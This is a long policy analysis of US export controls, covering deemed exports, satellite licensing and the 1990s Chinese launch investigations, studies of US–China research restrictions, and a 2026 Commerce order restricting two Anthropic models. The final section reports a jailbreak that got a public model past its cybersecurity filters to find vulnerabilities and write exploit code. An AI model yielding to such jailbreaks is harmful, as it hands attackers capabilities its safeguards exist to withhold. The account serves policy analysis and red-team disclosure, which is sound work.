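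An outreach trial would help to distinguish firms that don't know the rule from firms that are overcautious. BIS could explain the rule to a randomly chosen group of biotechnology firms and compare them with firms it had not yet contacted. More licence applications from the contacted firms would suggest that they had not known the rule. If they instead gave foreign staff more access without applying, they had probably been overcautious.

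The trend in applications is a poor substitute for such a trial. BIS decided 825 applications in fiscal year 2001 and 1,476 in 2016. But from 2013 the government moved many military and satellite items from the ITAR to the EAR, so Commerce's count began to include releases that used to need State's permission. The rise is therefore weak evidence that employers had become better informed.

### The exception for advanced chips

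When BIS restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports. American chip companies can therefore share the newly controlled technology and source code with Chinese employees in the United States without a licence under those rules, although they need one to send the same material to China. BIS made this decision with the National Security Council and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which together judged that access to foreign talent would benefit national security more than restricting deemed exports would.

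This was the first time in the rule's recent history that the government had openly weighed its drawbacks against its benefits for a technology it considered vital, and it decided against using the rule. The government based that decision on argument rather than measurement. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) did not dispute the decision but criticised BIS for having no plan to manage the risk. BIS was relying on companies to limit what their employees could see and had no programme to check whether they did.

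BIS replied that companies have their own reasons to protect trade secrets, and public comments had generally supported the exception. Companies said that licensing would make recruiting harder and could force them to remove experienced staff. The commenters had an obvious interest in the outcome, and the inspector general noted that BIS had not asked them about a plan to reduce the risk. In August 2024 BIS accepted the recommendation and promised more outreach to chip companies.

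The same audit checked 76 of the 17,801 licences BIS approved for exports to China between fiscal years 2018 and 2022 and found that officials had followed the regulations in all 76. As with the earlier audits, this does not show whether the technology stayed where the exporter said it would.

### Pressure on the research exclusion

Congress, by contrast, has been pushing for stricter licensing. In January 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) accused BIS of keeping a post-Cold War free-trade outlook, and wanted licensing officers to regulate business and be "more willing to deny licenses".

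The most serious recent threat to open research with China was a proposed funding restriction rather than an export control. The SAFE Research Act, which the House added to its annual defence bill in 2025, would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with people affiliated with certain institutions in China and other rival countries. It would have applied even to researchers who published their results openly, so it would have restricted much of the work that the fundamental research exclusion exempts from export controls. Congress dropped the Act from the final defence bill that December.

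BIS does not appear to have narrowed the fundamental research exclusion itself during this period. The changes listed in its annual report for 20 January to 30 September 2025 concern chips, firearms, Syria and particular foreign companies, and none refers to fundamental research in its title.

But BIS can restrict more of a laboratory's work without changing the exclusion, by adding items to the control list. In January 2025 it placed new controls on certain laboratory equipment and related technology because of concerns about biotechnology. Researchers can still publish what they discover with this equipment, but they may now need a licence before showing a foreign student the manufacturer's confidential information about how to build the equipment.

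## Official assessments of what the satellite controls protected

Governments restrict exports to keep useful knowledge from rival armed forces, and doing so may justify lost sales and abandoned research projects, so those losses alone do not prove that the controls were a mistake. Auditors never measured this benefit for the deemed-export rule. More is public about the satellite controls, because two congressional committees conducted investigations of the Chinese launches in 1998 and 1999, and the Departments of Defense and State assessed the risks of looser controls in 2012.

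### What the Chinese engineers learned

Officials worried more about companies sharing methods for finding and preventing faults in rockets than about satellites being stolen. A company can guard its satellite at the launch site, but its engineers have to talk to the people who built the rocket, and after a failed launch both sides want to find the cause.

The Intelsat 708 crash of February 1996 is the clearest example. Within two weeks the Chinese launch company blamed a broken wire in the inner frame of the guidance platform, which tracks the rocket's orientation. The review committee formed by Loral doubted this explanation because it did not fit the data transmitted during the flight. In May the committee sent the company a report that named two other possible locations for the fault, including the platform's follow-up frame, and recommended tests. Ten days later the Chinese engineers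 stopped testing the inner frame and turned to the follow-up frame, where they found the fault about a month later. They might have found it without help, but they had held to the wrong explanation for ten weeks. An interagency review in 1998 concluded that the committee's report may have helped them find the cause sooner.

After the Apstar-2 explosion, Hughes gave advice on calculating the loads on a rocket in flight that also applies to missiles. The Pentagon had only some of the documents when it judged how much Hughes had passed on.

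The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Impacts to U.S. National Security of Advanced Satellite Technology Exports* (1999) describes a third case, in which Pentagon monitors approved technical help to China. By 1994 a Chinese kick motor had failed in two of five tests. Engineers from Martin Marietta pointed out a weakness in the Chinese understanding of solid-fuel motors, which use technology similar to that in ballistic missiles, and recommended better test procedures. The committee knew of no later failures.

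### The findings of 1999

The House Select Committee's five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously concluded in *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China* (1999), usually called the Cox Report, that American advice had made Chinese rockets more reliable. They thought it "almost certain" that without this help China would not have made the improvements so soon, and possible or even likely that at least one more launch would have failed. The same rockets can carry military communications and reconnaissance satellites, so greater reliability helped China's military even if no missile improved.

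The committee was more cautious about missiles. It judged that China could adapt the guidance system for a future mobile missile, but would probably choose a better system if it had one. Hughes's advice on fairings might help with missiles carrying several warheads, if China decided to build them. The committee expected such uses mainly because the same Chinese organisations, and often the same people, worked on rockets and missiles.

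The Senate committee found no evidence that American know-how had reached the intercontinental missiles China had already deployed. It said China had largely deployed them before the United States approved the first satellite exports. The House committee dated all but two of the deployments to the 1990s, but agreed that the missiles' technology was decades old. The Senate committee also thought that help from other countries had probably contributed more to China's missile programme than the launches of American satellites.

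Both committees nevertheless concluded that the transfers threatened American security. The Senate committee applied the Pentagon's standard that no technology transfer should improve China's missile-related capabilities. A company could violate that standard by giving useful advice, even if China never built a better missile with it. The Pentagon concluded that Hughes's help had probably not altered the strategic balance, but that it still raised security concerns.

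The companies disputed the findings, and Hughes called the House report a worst-case scenario. The Los Angeles Times wrote in 2001 that later reports had found no significant benefit to China's nuclear weapons capabilities. This is consistent with the finding about rocket reliability, which had better evidence behind it.

The House report's most alarming findings mainly concerned nuclear espionage, not satellites. According to *The Cox Committee Report*, an assessment from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, the investigation widened in October 1998 to include possible espionage at the nuclear weapons laboratories. The committee concluded that China had stolen information on seven American warheads. This was a reason to expect China to exploit any lapse at a launch site, but stricter satellite licensing would not have prevented the thefts.

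The House committee endorsed State Department licensing partly because three launches had taken place without Pentagon monitors while Commerce was in charge. It also found that Hughes had not applied to State for permission to investigate the failures because the company knew State would probably refuse. The licensing requirement would therefore probably have kept a law-abiding company from investigating.

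A State Department licence did not guarantee good security. Intelsat 708 flew under one, and in January 1996 a monitor at the launch site reported unguarded facilities, unattended classified material and Chinese technicians who had been given access to advanced equipment by mistake. Loral's launch manager admitted serious breaches but said little could be done with three weeks to go before launch. The Senate committee blamed years of giving the monitors too little money, staff and training. Moving satellites to another control list would not fix that by itself. The 1999 law also made companies pay for monitoring, which may have mattered as much as the change of department.

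### Denying China the launches

Both committees argued that the launches helped China even if nobody leaked anything, because they brought in money and gave Chinese engineers experience. The House committee thought the original reasons for allowing the launches no longer applied. The United States had been short of rockets after the 1986 Challenger disaster, and it had wanted China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. The Senate committee recommended that Congress consider phasing out the launches.

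If the policy aimed to deny China this business, lost Chinese sales were a cost of the policy, not a sign that it had failed. That cost looked modest, since American makers used Chinese rockets for only 6 per cent of their launches in 1997. The figure somewhat understates the cost, because China often demanded launch contracts in return for access to its telecommunications market. If the State Department was right that competition and technical faults explained part of the sales lost elsewhere, the controls cost the industry less than it claimed.

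The controls stopped launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets. According to the 2012 *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* by the Departments of Defense and State, four American satellites flew on Chinese rockets in December 1998 and June 1999 under earlier approvals, and no president had granted a waiver for another since. China's rocket programme still kept growing. It made 15 launches in 2010, all for Chinese programmes, compared with 14 by the United States. The lack of foreign payloads that year suggests that the ban limited China's commercial business, but the Chinese government's demand was enough to sustain the programme.

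Enforcing a ban on Chinese launches requires some control over sales to allies, because a European company could otherwise buy American parts, build a satellite and launch it from China. But the United States could enforce the ban without requiring a munitions licence for a satellite that an ally will launch from French Guiana.

### The 2012 risk assessment

Congress ordered the assessment in section 1248 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2010. Specialists from Defense, State, Commerce, NASA and the intelligence agencies reviewed the satellite category of the munitions list. They considered whether each item was designed for military or intelligence work, whether governments were its main users, whether other countries also made it, and how much of an advantage it gave.

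They then redrafted the category so that measurable features would decide which list an item belonged on. Under the existing rules, a mechanism for unfolding an antenna was a munition if someone had modified it to fit a satellite, even though it had no military function. The new draft would treat only the items it described as munitions, and everything else would move to Commerce. The departments called this division a "bright line".

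| Safe to move to Commerce | To stay on the munitions list |
|---|---|
| Communications satellites without classified components | Satellites with purely military or intelligence missions |
| Remote-sensing satellites below set performance limits | More capable ones, including many optical satellites with an aperture above 35 centimetres |
| Parts for these satellites, below similar limits | Specialised parts, such as antennas more than 25 metres across |
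| | Help with foreign launches and failure investigations, for satellites on either list |

The last entry matters most for the events of the 1990s. The departments judged that the risk of an unauthorised transfer was greatest during failure investigations, because an engineer's explanation can be more useful than a captured part. The kind of help Hughes and Loral gave would therefore still need the State Department's permission, whichever list the satellite was on.

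The departments thought even the items in the left-hand column could help a country with little space experience develop basic military communications, imaging and jamming. They supported the move only because Commerce would still require licences for most destinations outside a group of 36 allies and partners.

Munitions licensing did little for security in that group of countries. In 2011 the Pentagon reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to them. It approved 95.7 per cent without extra conditions and another 4 per cent with some, and denied or returned about six. The departments concluded that the reviews wasted effort on transfers they would approve anyway, although a low refusal rate can leave out the effect of applications that companies never made.

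The assessment does include one example of a control that worked. China had recently tried to buy a complete constellation of European imaging satellites, and American re-export rules blocked the sale because the satellites contained American technology. The departments proposed to keep that technology on the munitions list. This is better evidence of a benefit than anything in the 1999 reports, because the rules prevented a specific purchase. The military value of blocking the sale is harder to judge, since China could already buy high-resolution images from American, European, Canadian and Indian companies, and it launched nine remote-sensing satellites in 2010. But owning the constellation would have let China decide what to photograph and when.

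The departments also credited Pentagon monitoring, which had covered more than 100 launches since fiscal year 2000 without a known unauthorised transfer. The Pentagon was assessing its own programme, and monitors can report only the leaks they notice. None of those launches took place in China, so they are not evidence that monitoring would have worked there.

Some of the monitoring was also poorly targeted. The law required guards in Russia for a table that had held a satellite, even after the satellite was on its rocket, but it did not require anyone to monitor American and Russian engineers discussing how to modify a Russian engine for a new American rocket. The Pentagon could monitor such talks, but only at its own expense.

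The assessment was a structured expert judgement about future risk. It used the method that the Obama administration had adopted for its export control reform, which was already under way. The conclusions came from departments carrying out a policy, not from an independent evaluator, though this does not make them wrong.

### Why China stayed barred

The departments gave two main reasons for excluding China. Its civilian and military space industries were so closely connected that a part sold to one would probably reach the other. It also had a record of acquiring technology through reverse engineering, cyber operations and smuggling. The Commerce and Justice Departments had identified at least 26 major cases since 2006 in which controlled technology was linked to China, some involving space equipment.

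Moving satellites to Commerce Department control would have accidentally weakened the ban, because parts no longer classed as munitions could have reached China in European satellites. The departments therefore proposed a policy of refusing licences for such exports. They also proposed the zero threshold that the 2014 rules adopted, under which any amount of American parts would make a foreign satellite subject to the controls.

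They treated Russia differently, preferring case-by-case review and monitoring to a complete ban, although they also worried that its industry would divert technology to military uses. Russia already had long experience with rockets and intercontinental missiles, and the United States relied on it to reach the International Space Station.

The departments inferred from China's significant advances under munitions sanctions that it would have advanced further with legal access to American technology. That is plausible, but the advances could also mean that the sanctions made little difference. The departments also argued in the assessment that strict controls on widely available items "will not stop" the development of foreign space systems. Both claims can be true if the ban matters only for technology that China cannot easily get elsewhere, but the departments did not say how much of the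 controlled technology that was.

### The case that broad controls weaken security

Ten years earlier, CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2002), the report of a commission directed by James Lewis, had argued that the 1999 rules were harming the security they were meant to protect. The commission accepted that restriction had worked when the United States had a near monopoly on advanced satellites, and it wanted to keep restricting the few technologies that were still unique, particularly in imaging. It objected to treating routine equipment the same way.

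In its account, the harm came through the market. Lost exports would weaken the companies that also built American military satellites, and foreign firms would use the extra sales to improve their technology. European companies had already taken the lead in travelling wave tubes, which amplify a satellite's signals. The United States would also know less about foreign satellites if its companies did not help build them. It would have less influence in a crisis, because it can more easily ask an American imaging company than a foreign one to stop selling pictures of a battlefield.

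Some of the commission's evidence was weak. The commission cited a rise in imports from 19 per cent of the spacecraft and parts used in the United States in 1998 to 49 per cent in 1999. But satellites take years to build, so the new rules can hardly have caused most of that rise. The share then rose to 71 per cent and fell back to about 46. The commission also acknowledged that exchange rates, new suppliers and European industrial policy had contributed to the American decline.

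Its prediction that government demand would not be enough to sustain the industry was partly wrong. By 2008, government orders were keeping the large contractors healthy, but not all of their suppliers. The industrial argument therefore holds better for small parts makers than for companies that build whole satellites.

The National Research Council's 2009 report *Beyond "Fortress America"* extended the criticism of satellite controls to controls on science and technology in general, and also argued that broad controls weaken national security. The 2012 assessment accepted much of this reasoning for trade with allies. On China, Lewis's commission and the departments held similar views about the most advanced equipment, since both wanted to protect what only the United States could make.

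### Was China slowed?

None of these assessments estimated how many months or years the controls delayed a Chinese programme. The Senate committee expected that even the effect of American help that had already leaked would be difficult to measure. It warned that any effect on missiles might not show for years, if at all, and would be hard to separate from the effects of China's own improvements and help from other countries.

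Counting rocket failures also would not settle whether American advice made Chinese rockets more reliable. Suppose the advice had cut their failure rate from 10 to 5 per cent. An analyst would need about 430 launches before the advice and another 430 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change with a standard statistical test. At the 2010 rate of 15 launches a year, each set of launches would take nearly 30 years.

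A better study would record when China first flew its own version of each main part of a modern satellite. It would then compare the parts China could buy from Europe or Russia with those that only American companies made. If the controls slowed China, its progress on the American-only parts should have fallen further behind its progress on the others after 1999. The study would also need data from before 1999, because the American-only parts may be harder to make, in which case China would have been late with them under any rules.

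The researchers would also have to know what China obtained illegally. A smuggled part shows that someone evaded the control, but also that China wanted the part enough to take the risk, and may have paid more or waited longer for it. A ban can also lead China to develop its own version of a part it would otherwise have kept buying, in which case the United States gets a few years' advantage and then loses both the sales and the ability to cut off supply. A study would therefore need to follow each component for a decade or more, using Chinese technical histories and intelligence files that the government would have to declassify.

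## Statistical studies of limits on foreign collaborators

Researchers have compared affected and unaffected groups over time for the American crackdown on scientific ties with China that began in 2018, but no study of the satellite rules has done so. American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China kept publishing nearly as many papers, but those papers received about 10 per cent fewer citations than they otherwise would have. These estimates are much better than any for satellites, though they are hard to apply to export controls because the crackdown relied on investigations and prosecutions instead of licences.

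### The NIH investigations

In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked American universities to look into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known investigations had involved at least 214 scientists, and about 90 per cent of the investigations concerned money or activities in China. Some scientists lost their grants or jobs.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 senior life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors all worked in other countries. It followed both groups' papers from 2015 to 2021.

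This method is called difference-in-differences. The table illustrates it with each group's average citations per scientist per year for papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

| | Papers from 2015–18 | Papers from 2019–21 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists with past co-authors in China | 342 | 128 | −63% |
| Scientists with foreign co-authors only elsewhere | 106 | 44 | −58% |

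Citations fell in both groups, largely because newer papers have had less time to collect them. In the comparison group, which indicates how far citations would have fallen without the investigations, later papers received about 42 per cent as many citations as earlier ones. If citations for the scientists with Chinese co-authors had fallen by the same proportion, they would have averaged about 143. They averaged 128, and the difference of about 10 per cent is the estimated effect of the investigations.

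The calculation uses proportions because the scientists with Chinese co-authors started with three times as many citations. Subtracting the raw changes would put their loss at about 150 citations a year, more than they received in total after 2018.

A difference-in-differences estimate is reliable only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the investigations. Nobody can observe this directly, but Jia and colleagues found that the groups did move in parallel until 2018. They also reweighted the comparison group to match the other group in past papers, citations, NIH-funded work and share of Asian scientists, and the result hardly changed. Their main estimates are a 2 per cent fall in biomedical papers and a 10 per cent fall in citations to them. The fall in citations was similar in top journals and lower-ranked ones, and it remained when they excluded papers about Covid-19.

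The pandemic is still the main reason for doubt, because China's strict pandemic rules would have hurt scientists who worked with China more than other scientists. Jia and colleagues reply that the gap between the two groups opened in 2019, before those rules, and was widest in fields with the most NIH funding and the most US–China papers. The timing is the stronger argument, since the rules would also have done the most damage in fields with many US–China papers.

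The known investigations involved too few scientists to explain most of the fall. Even if all 214 were in the sample, they would make up less than 1 per cent of the scientists in it with Chinese co-authors. Universities with publicly reported investigations did no worse than others. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom had worked or planned to work with colleagues in China. Some said they could legally continue collaborating while holding federal grants, but feared intense scrutiny if they made a mistake in their paperwork. Satellite companies described the same kind of overcompliance. The fall in citations may overstate the damage to the research, because Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the papers were worse or other scientists had become less willing to cite them.

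### Lost grants and changes of subject

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined grants across science and engineering. It matched 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues in 2009–13 with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors worked in other countries. From 2019, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the comparison group. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5 per cent of the comparison group. The study does not establish whether agencies rejected more applications from the scientists with Chinese co-authors or those scientists applied less often.

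Many of the affected scientists moved to new research topics, and those who switched lost less funding on average. But switching helped only senior scientists and those in less sensitive fields, and it did not protect scientists of Asian descent. In sensitive fields such as nanotechnology, those who switched lost more than those who did not. The evidence on switching is weaker than the evidence on the overall funding loss, because scientists chose whether to switch, and those with good prospects in another field may have been the most likely to do so.

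### Researchers in China

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in November 2018 and ended it in early 2022. Few of its cases included espionage charges, and many involved researchers who had not disclosed Chinese affiliations or income while receiving federal money.

*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on researchers in China. It used publications from 2013 to 2021 to compare 23,662 researchers who had relied heavily on American co-authors and had no European ones with 17,858 who had relied heavily on European co-authors and had no American ones. It treated the Initiative and the NIH investigations as a single shock because they began three months apart.

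The researchers who had relied on Americans published about 1 per cent fewer papers than they would have otherwise, a barely significant difference. Their citations fell by 6 per cent, and their papers in the most-cited 5 per cent of journals fell by 9 per cent. Citations fell most among the most-cited third of researchers, by about 13 per cent, compared with 6 per cent among the middle third.

The American partner's role also mattered. In most laboratory sciences, the last author listed on a paper is the senior scientist who guided the work. Researchers whose American partners were usually last authors published 23 per cent fewer papers in top journals. Those whose partners were usually middle authors, who tend to play supporting roles, saw little change.

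Aghion and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the shock had come in 2010 and found no similar break. Citations from other Chinese authors also fell, so American reluctance to cite Chinese work cannot fully explain the decline. The parallel-trends assumption is weaker here than in the NIH study. Without adjustments for field, seniority and earlier output, the two groups' trends often differed even before 2018, so the estimates depend on those adjustments being right.

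### Students and researchers of Chinese descent

In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) date the start of the shock to 2016, when hostile rhetoric about China increased during the presidential campaign. Their data end in 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain their results. They collected the online CVs of 129,223 doctoral students and inferred from each name whether the student was ethnically Chinese.

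After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, relative to other students. About 24 per cent of all students in the sample went to the United States, so this was a fall of 15 per cent. The drop was larger, at 5.7 points, among students from top universities. Flynn and colleagues estimate that about 5,760 Chinese students stayed away between 2016 and 2019. Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities also became 4 per cent less likely to take their first job in the United States. The data come from CVs posted online, and people who post them tend to publish more than others, so the figures may not apply to all students.

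Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8 to 11 per cent less productive than matched colleagues, and 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing. The productivity estimate depends on who is in the sample. An earlier version of the paper, which included only people who had published in 2008–12, found that the number of papers fell by only 2 per cent. Newer researchers may have been affected more, or the later estimate may be less reliable because those researchers had no early publication record to match on.

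Flynn and colleagues attribute much of the effect to perceived hostility. The effect began before the main policies of 2018 and extended to researchers with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese given names, many of whom were probably Chinese Americans. As citizens, they would not be foreign persons under the deemed-export rule.

### Lists of companies, universities and technologies

The Entity List is closer to a deemed-export rule than the investigations are, because it works through licences. The list includes Chinese universities, but the statistical studies have mostly examined companies. Economists disagree about whether listing leads a company to innovate less or more.

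Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found that listing significantly reduced companies' revenue, employment and assets. By contrast, Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that companies on Chinese stock exchanges spent more on research and applied for more patents after the United States listed them. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports a rise of about 17 per cent in research intensity the following year. Intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue, so it can rise just because revenue falls. Falling revenue would not explain the extra patent applications, which suggest that some companies were trying to replace what they could no longer buy.

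*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technologies instead of people, so its design is the closest match to a rule that controls named items. American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields, relative to unrestricted ones. Applications there by Chinese and other foreign inventors did not fall significantly. But a company that cannot sell in China has little reason to patent there, so the fall may reflect lost sales more than a reduced flow of knowledge.

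A recent Pentagon rule could allow a better study of universities. According to Kharon, a company that sells research on sanctions and trade risks, since the start of fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to fund fundamental research involving organisations on its "1286 list", which now includes Chinese civilian universities. Researchers could compare American scientists whose co-authors work at listed universities with those whose co-authors work at similar unlisted ones. Both groups would have Chinese partners, so general tension with China should affect them about equally.

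### Why a licence rule is different

NIH investigations examined scientists' past conduct, such as whether they had reported a Chinese grant, and could end careers. Scientists could not rule out that risk by checking whether their equipment was on a list. Deemed-export rules, by contrast, restrict named technology, and employers can apply for licences, which BIS rarely denies.

The fundamental research exclusion also covers most of the work that these studies count, since their main outcomes are published papers and citations. If scientists understood the deemed-export rule perfectly, it would prevent few of those papers. The 10 per cent fall in citations is therefore a poor forecast of how much a new licence rule would harm research, though it is a better guide to the effects of funding bans or of penalties for working with particular institutions.

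A licence rule could still do similar damage if scientists were unsure what it covered or expected to be prosecuted for an honest mistake. Universities gave up lawful space projects for those reasons. No study has estimated how many biologists would give up lawful research under such a rule.

For AI-driven biology, the results by field are more useful than the averages. The earlier version of Flynn and colleagues' paper compared researchers in China who had mainly cited American work with those who had mainly cited British work. Overall, the two groups' output did not differ significantly after 2016. But biologists in the American-citing group published about 12 per cent fewer papers than those in the British-citing group, possibly because of the NIH investigations. Li and colleagues found that American scientists who stopped publishing were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics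 and the physical sciences. A team that builds biological AI models needs people from both biology and computing, so it could be affected by losses in both fields.

The finding about senior partners probably also applies to biological AI. Excluding a foreign scientist who designs a model and directs the project is likely to harm the research more than excluding one who runs routine tests.

Several of the scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed had depended on laboratories and machines in China. Losing these may matter less to a group that works mainly with public code and sequence data. It could continue without them unless new limits also cut off its access to data.

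### Whether others replaced the lost work

American scientists did not make up for the papers they lost with Chinese colleagues by writing more with partners in other countries. Researchers in China were as likely as before to publish with someone new, but the average citation record of their co-authors declined. Aghion and colleagues suggest that Europe may have gained most from the change. The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, reports that Chinese researchers also strengthened ties with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

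Ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to start a doctorate in the United States and 2.2 points more likely to start one in another English-speaking country. They did not become more likely to enrol in China. Most of the students the United States lost therefore probably still trained as scientists, and some of their later work may benefit American allies.

Aghion and colleagues found that the researchers in their sample lost about 355 papers a year in top journals, around 1 per cent of China's output of such papers. For the whole country, they roughly estimated a loss of about 20 per cent, or 60,000 papers in 2021 instead of 72,000. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that each lost American collaboration harmed other researchers as much as the heavily dependent ones in the sample, and that the restrictions caused the entire decline in American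 co-authorship after 2017.

China's research output kept growing quickly despite the restrictions. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) counts about 604,000 Chinese publications in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025. The share with no foreign co-author rose from 77 to 82 per cent, although papers with foreign co-authors continued to receive more citations. Output might have grown faster without the restrictions, but any loss was small compared with this growth.

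The long-term effect is uncertain, because most of these studies cover only three or four years after the shock. Glennon told Research & Development World that many studies have found that losing a collaborator permanently reduces a researcher's productivity. Jia and colleagues found that in the fields where American scientists with Chinese partners lost the most citations, American and Chinese output both grew more slowly in 2019–21, relative to 48 other countries, than in less affected fields. This suggests that research within each country did not fully replace the lost work.

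## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two AI models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to get a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It was the first known use of export law to cut off access to an AI model that people were already using. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, including Americans, and Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days. The government was concerned about cybersecurity, not biology. But the order raised the question of whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting the model, which also matters for biological AI models.

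### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic late in the afternoon of 12 June. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, Anthropic had to obtain an individual licence for any export of the models, including deemed exports, or face criminal and civil penalties. The order therefore covered foreign nationals inside the United States, even Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government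 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick had given no details of the security concern. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June in a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 still needed a licence. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

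### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version, which came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence officials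 in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce does not appear to have published that evaluation.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. It tested less capable models and found that many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if the result is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from Chinese intelligence, which could have used Kimi.

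The better argument for the order is the risk from jailbreaks that nobody had found yet. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic also concedes that someone will probably discover a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of such abilities. A government could reasonably want stronger safeguards before the public had access to that model. It is less obvious why the restriction should depend on nationality, since American criminals could use the same jailbreak.

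Anthropic settled the dispute partly by training a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models.

### The letter and the provisions it cited

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS does not have to give public notice or invite comments first. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The State, Defense and Energy Departments normally review licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that they had not reviewed this letter and did not have to.

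Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern some factual basis. But the order applied equally to foreign nationals such as a Canadian accountant, and the firm knows of no precedent for using this section to require licences worldwide.

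The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It suits a worldwide order better but may require a slower procedure. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and, if so, why people could still use them.

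Neither provision makes clear what the controlled item was. The models would count as technology only if they were required for some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one.

### Whether using a model exports it

Without a release there is no deemed export. Commerce could point to three things that might reach the user of an AI model.

| Possible export | Foreign nationals affected | Main difficulty for Commerce |
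|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model | Employees who can open the files | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Particular answers | Users whose answers contain controlled technology | Most answers contain none |
| Any use of the running model | All users | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service |

Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export law. But Fable 5's weights stay on servers and users send prompts over the internet, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. It might have barred some of the researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

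The order went much further by treating any use of the models as an export. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches the word "release" too far. A user sees an answer, but not the weights, architecture or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. It had also told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

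A bill in Congress also suggests that BIS lacks authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled items. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that authority. The House would have had less reason to pass it if BIS already had the authority, although legislators sometimes act just to remove doubt.

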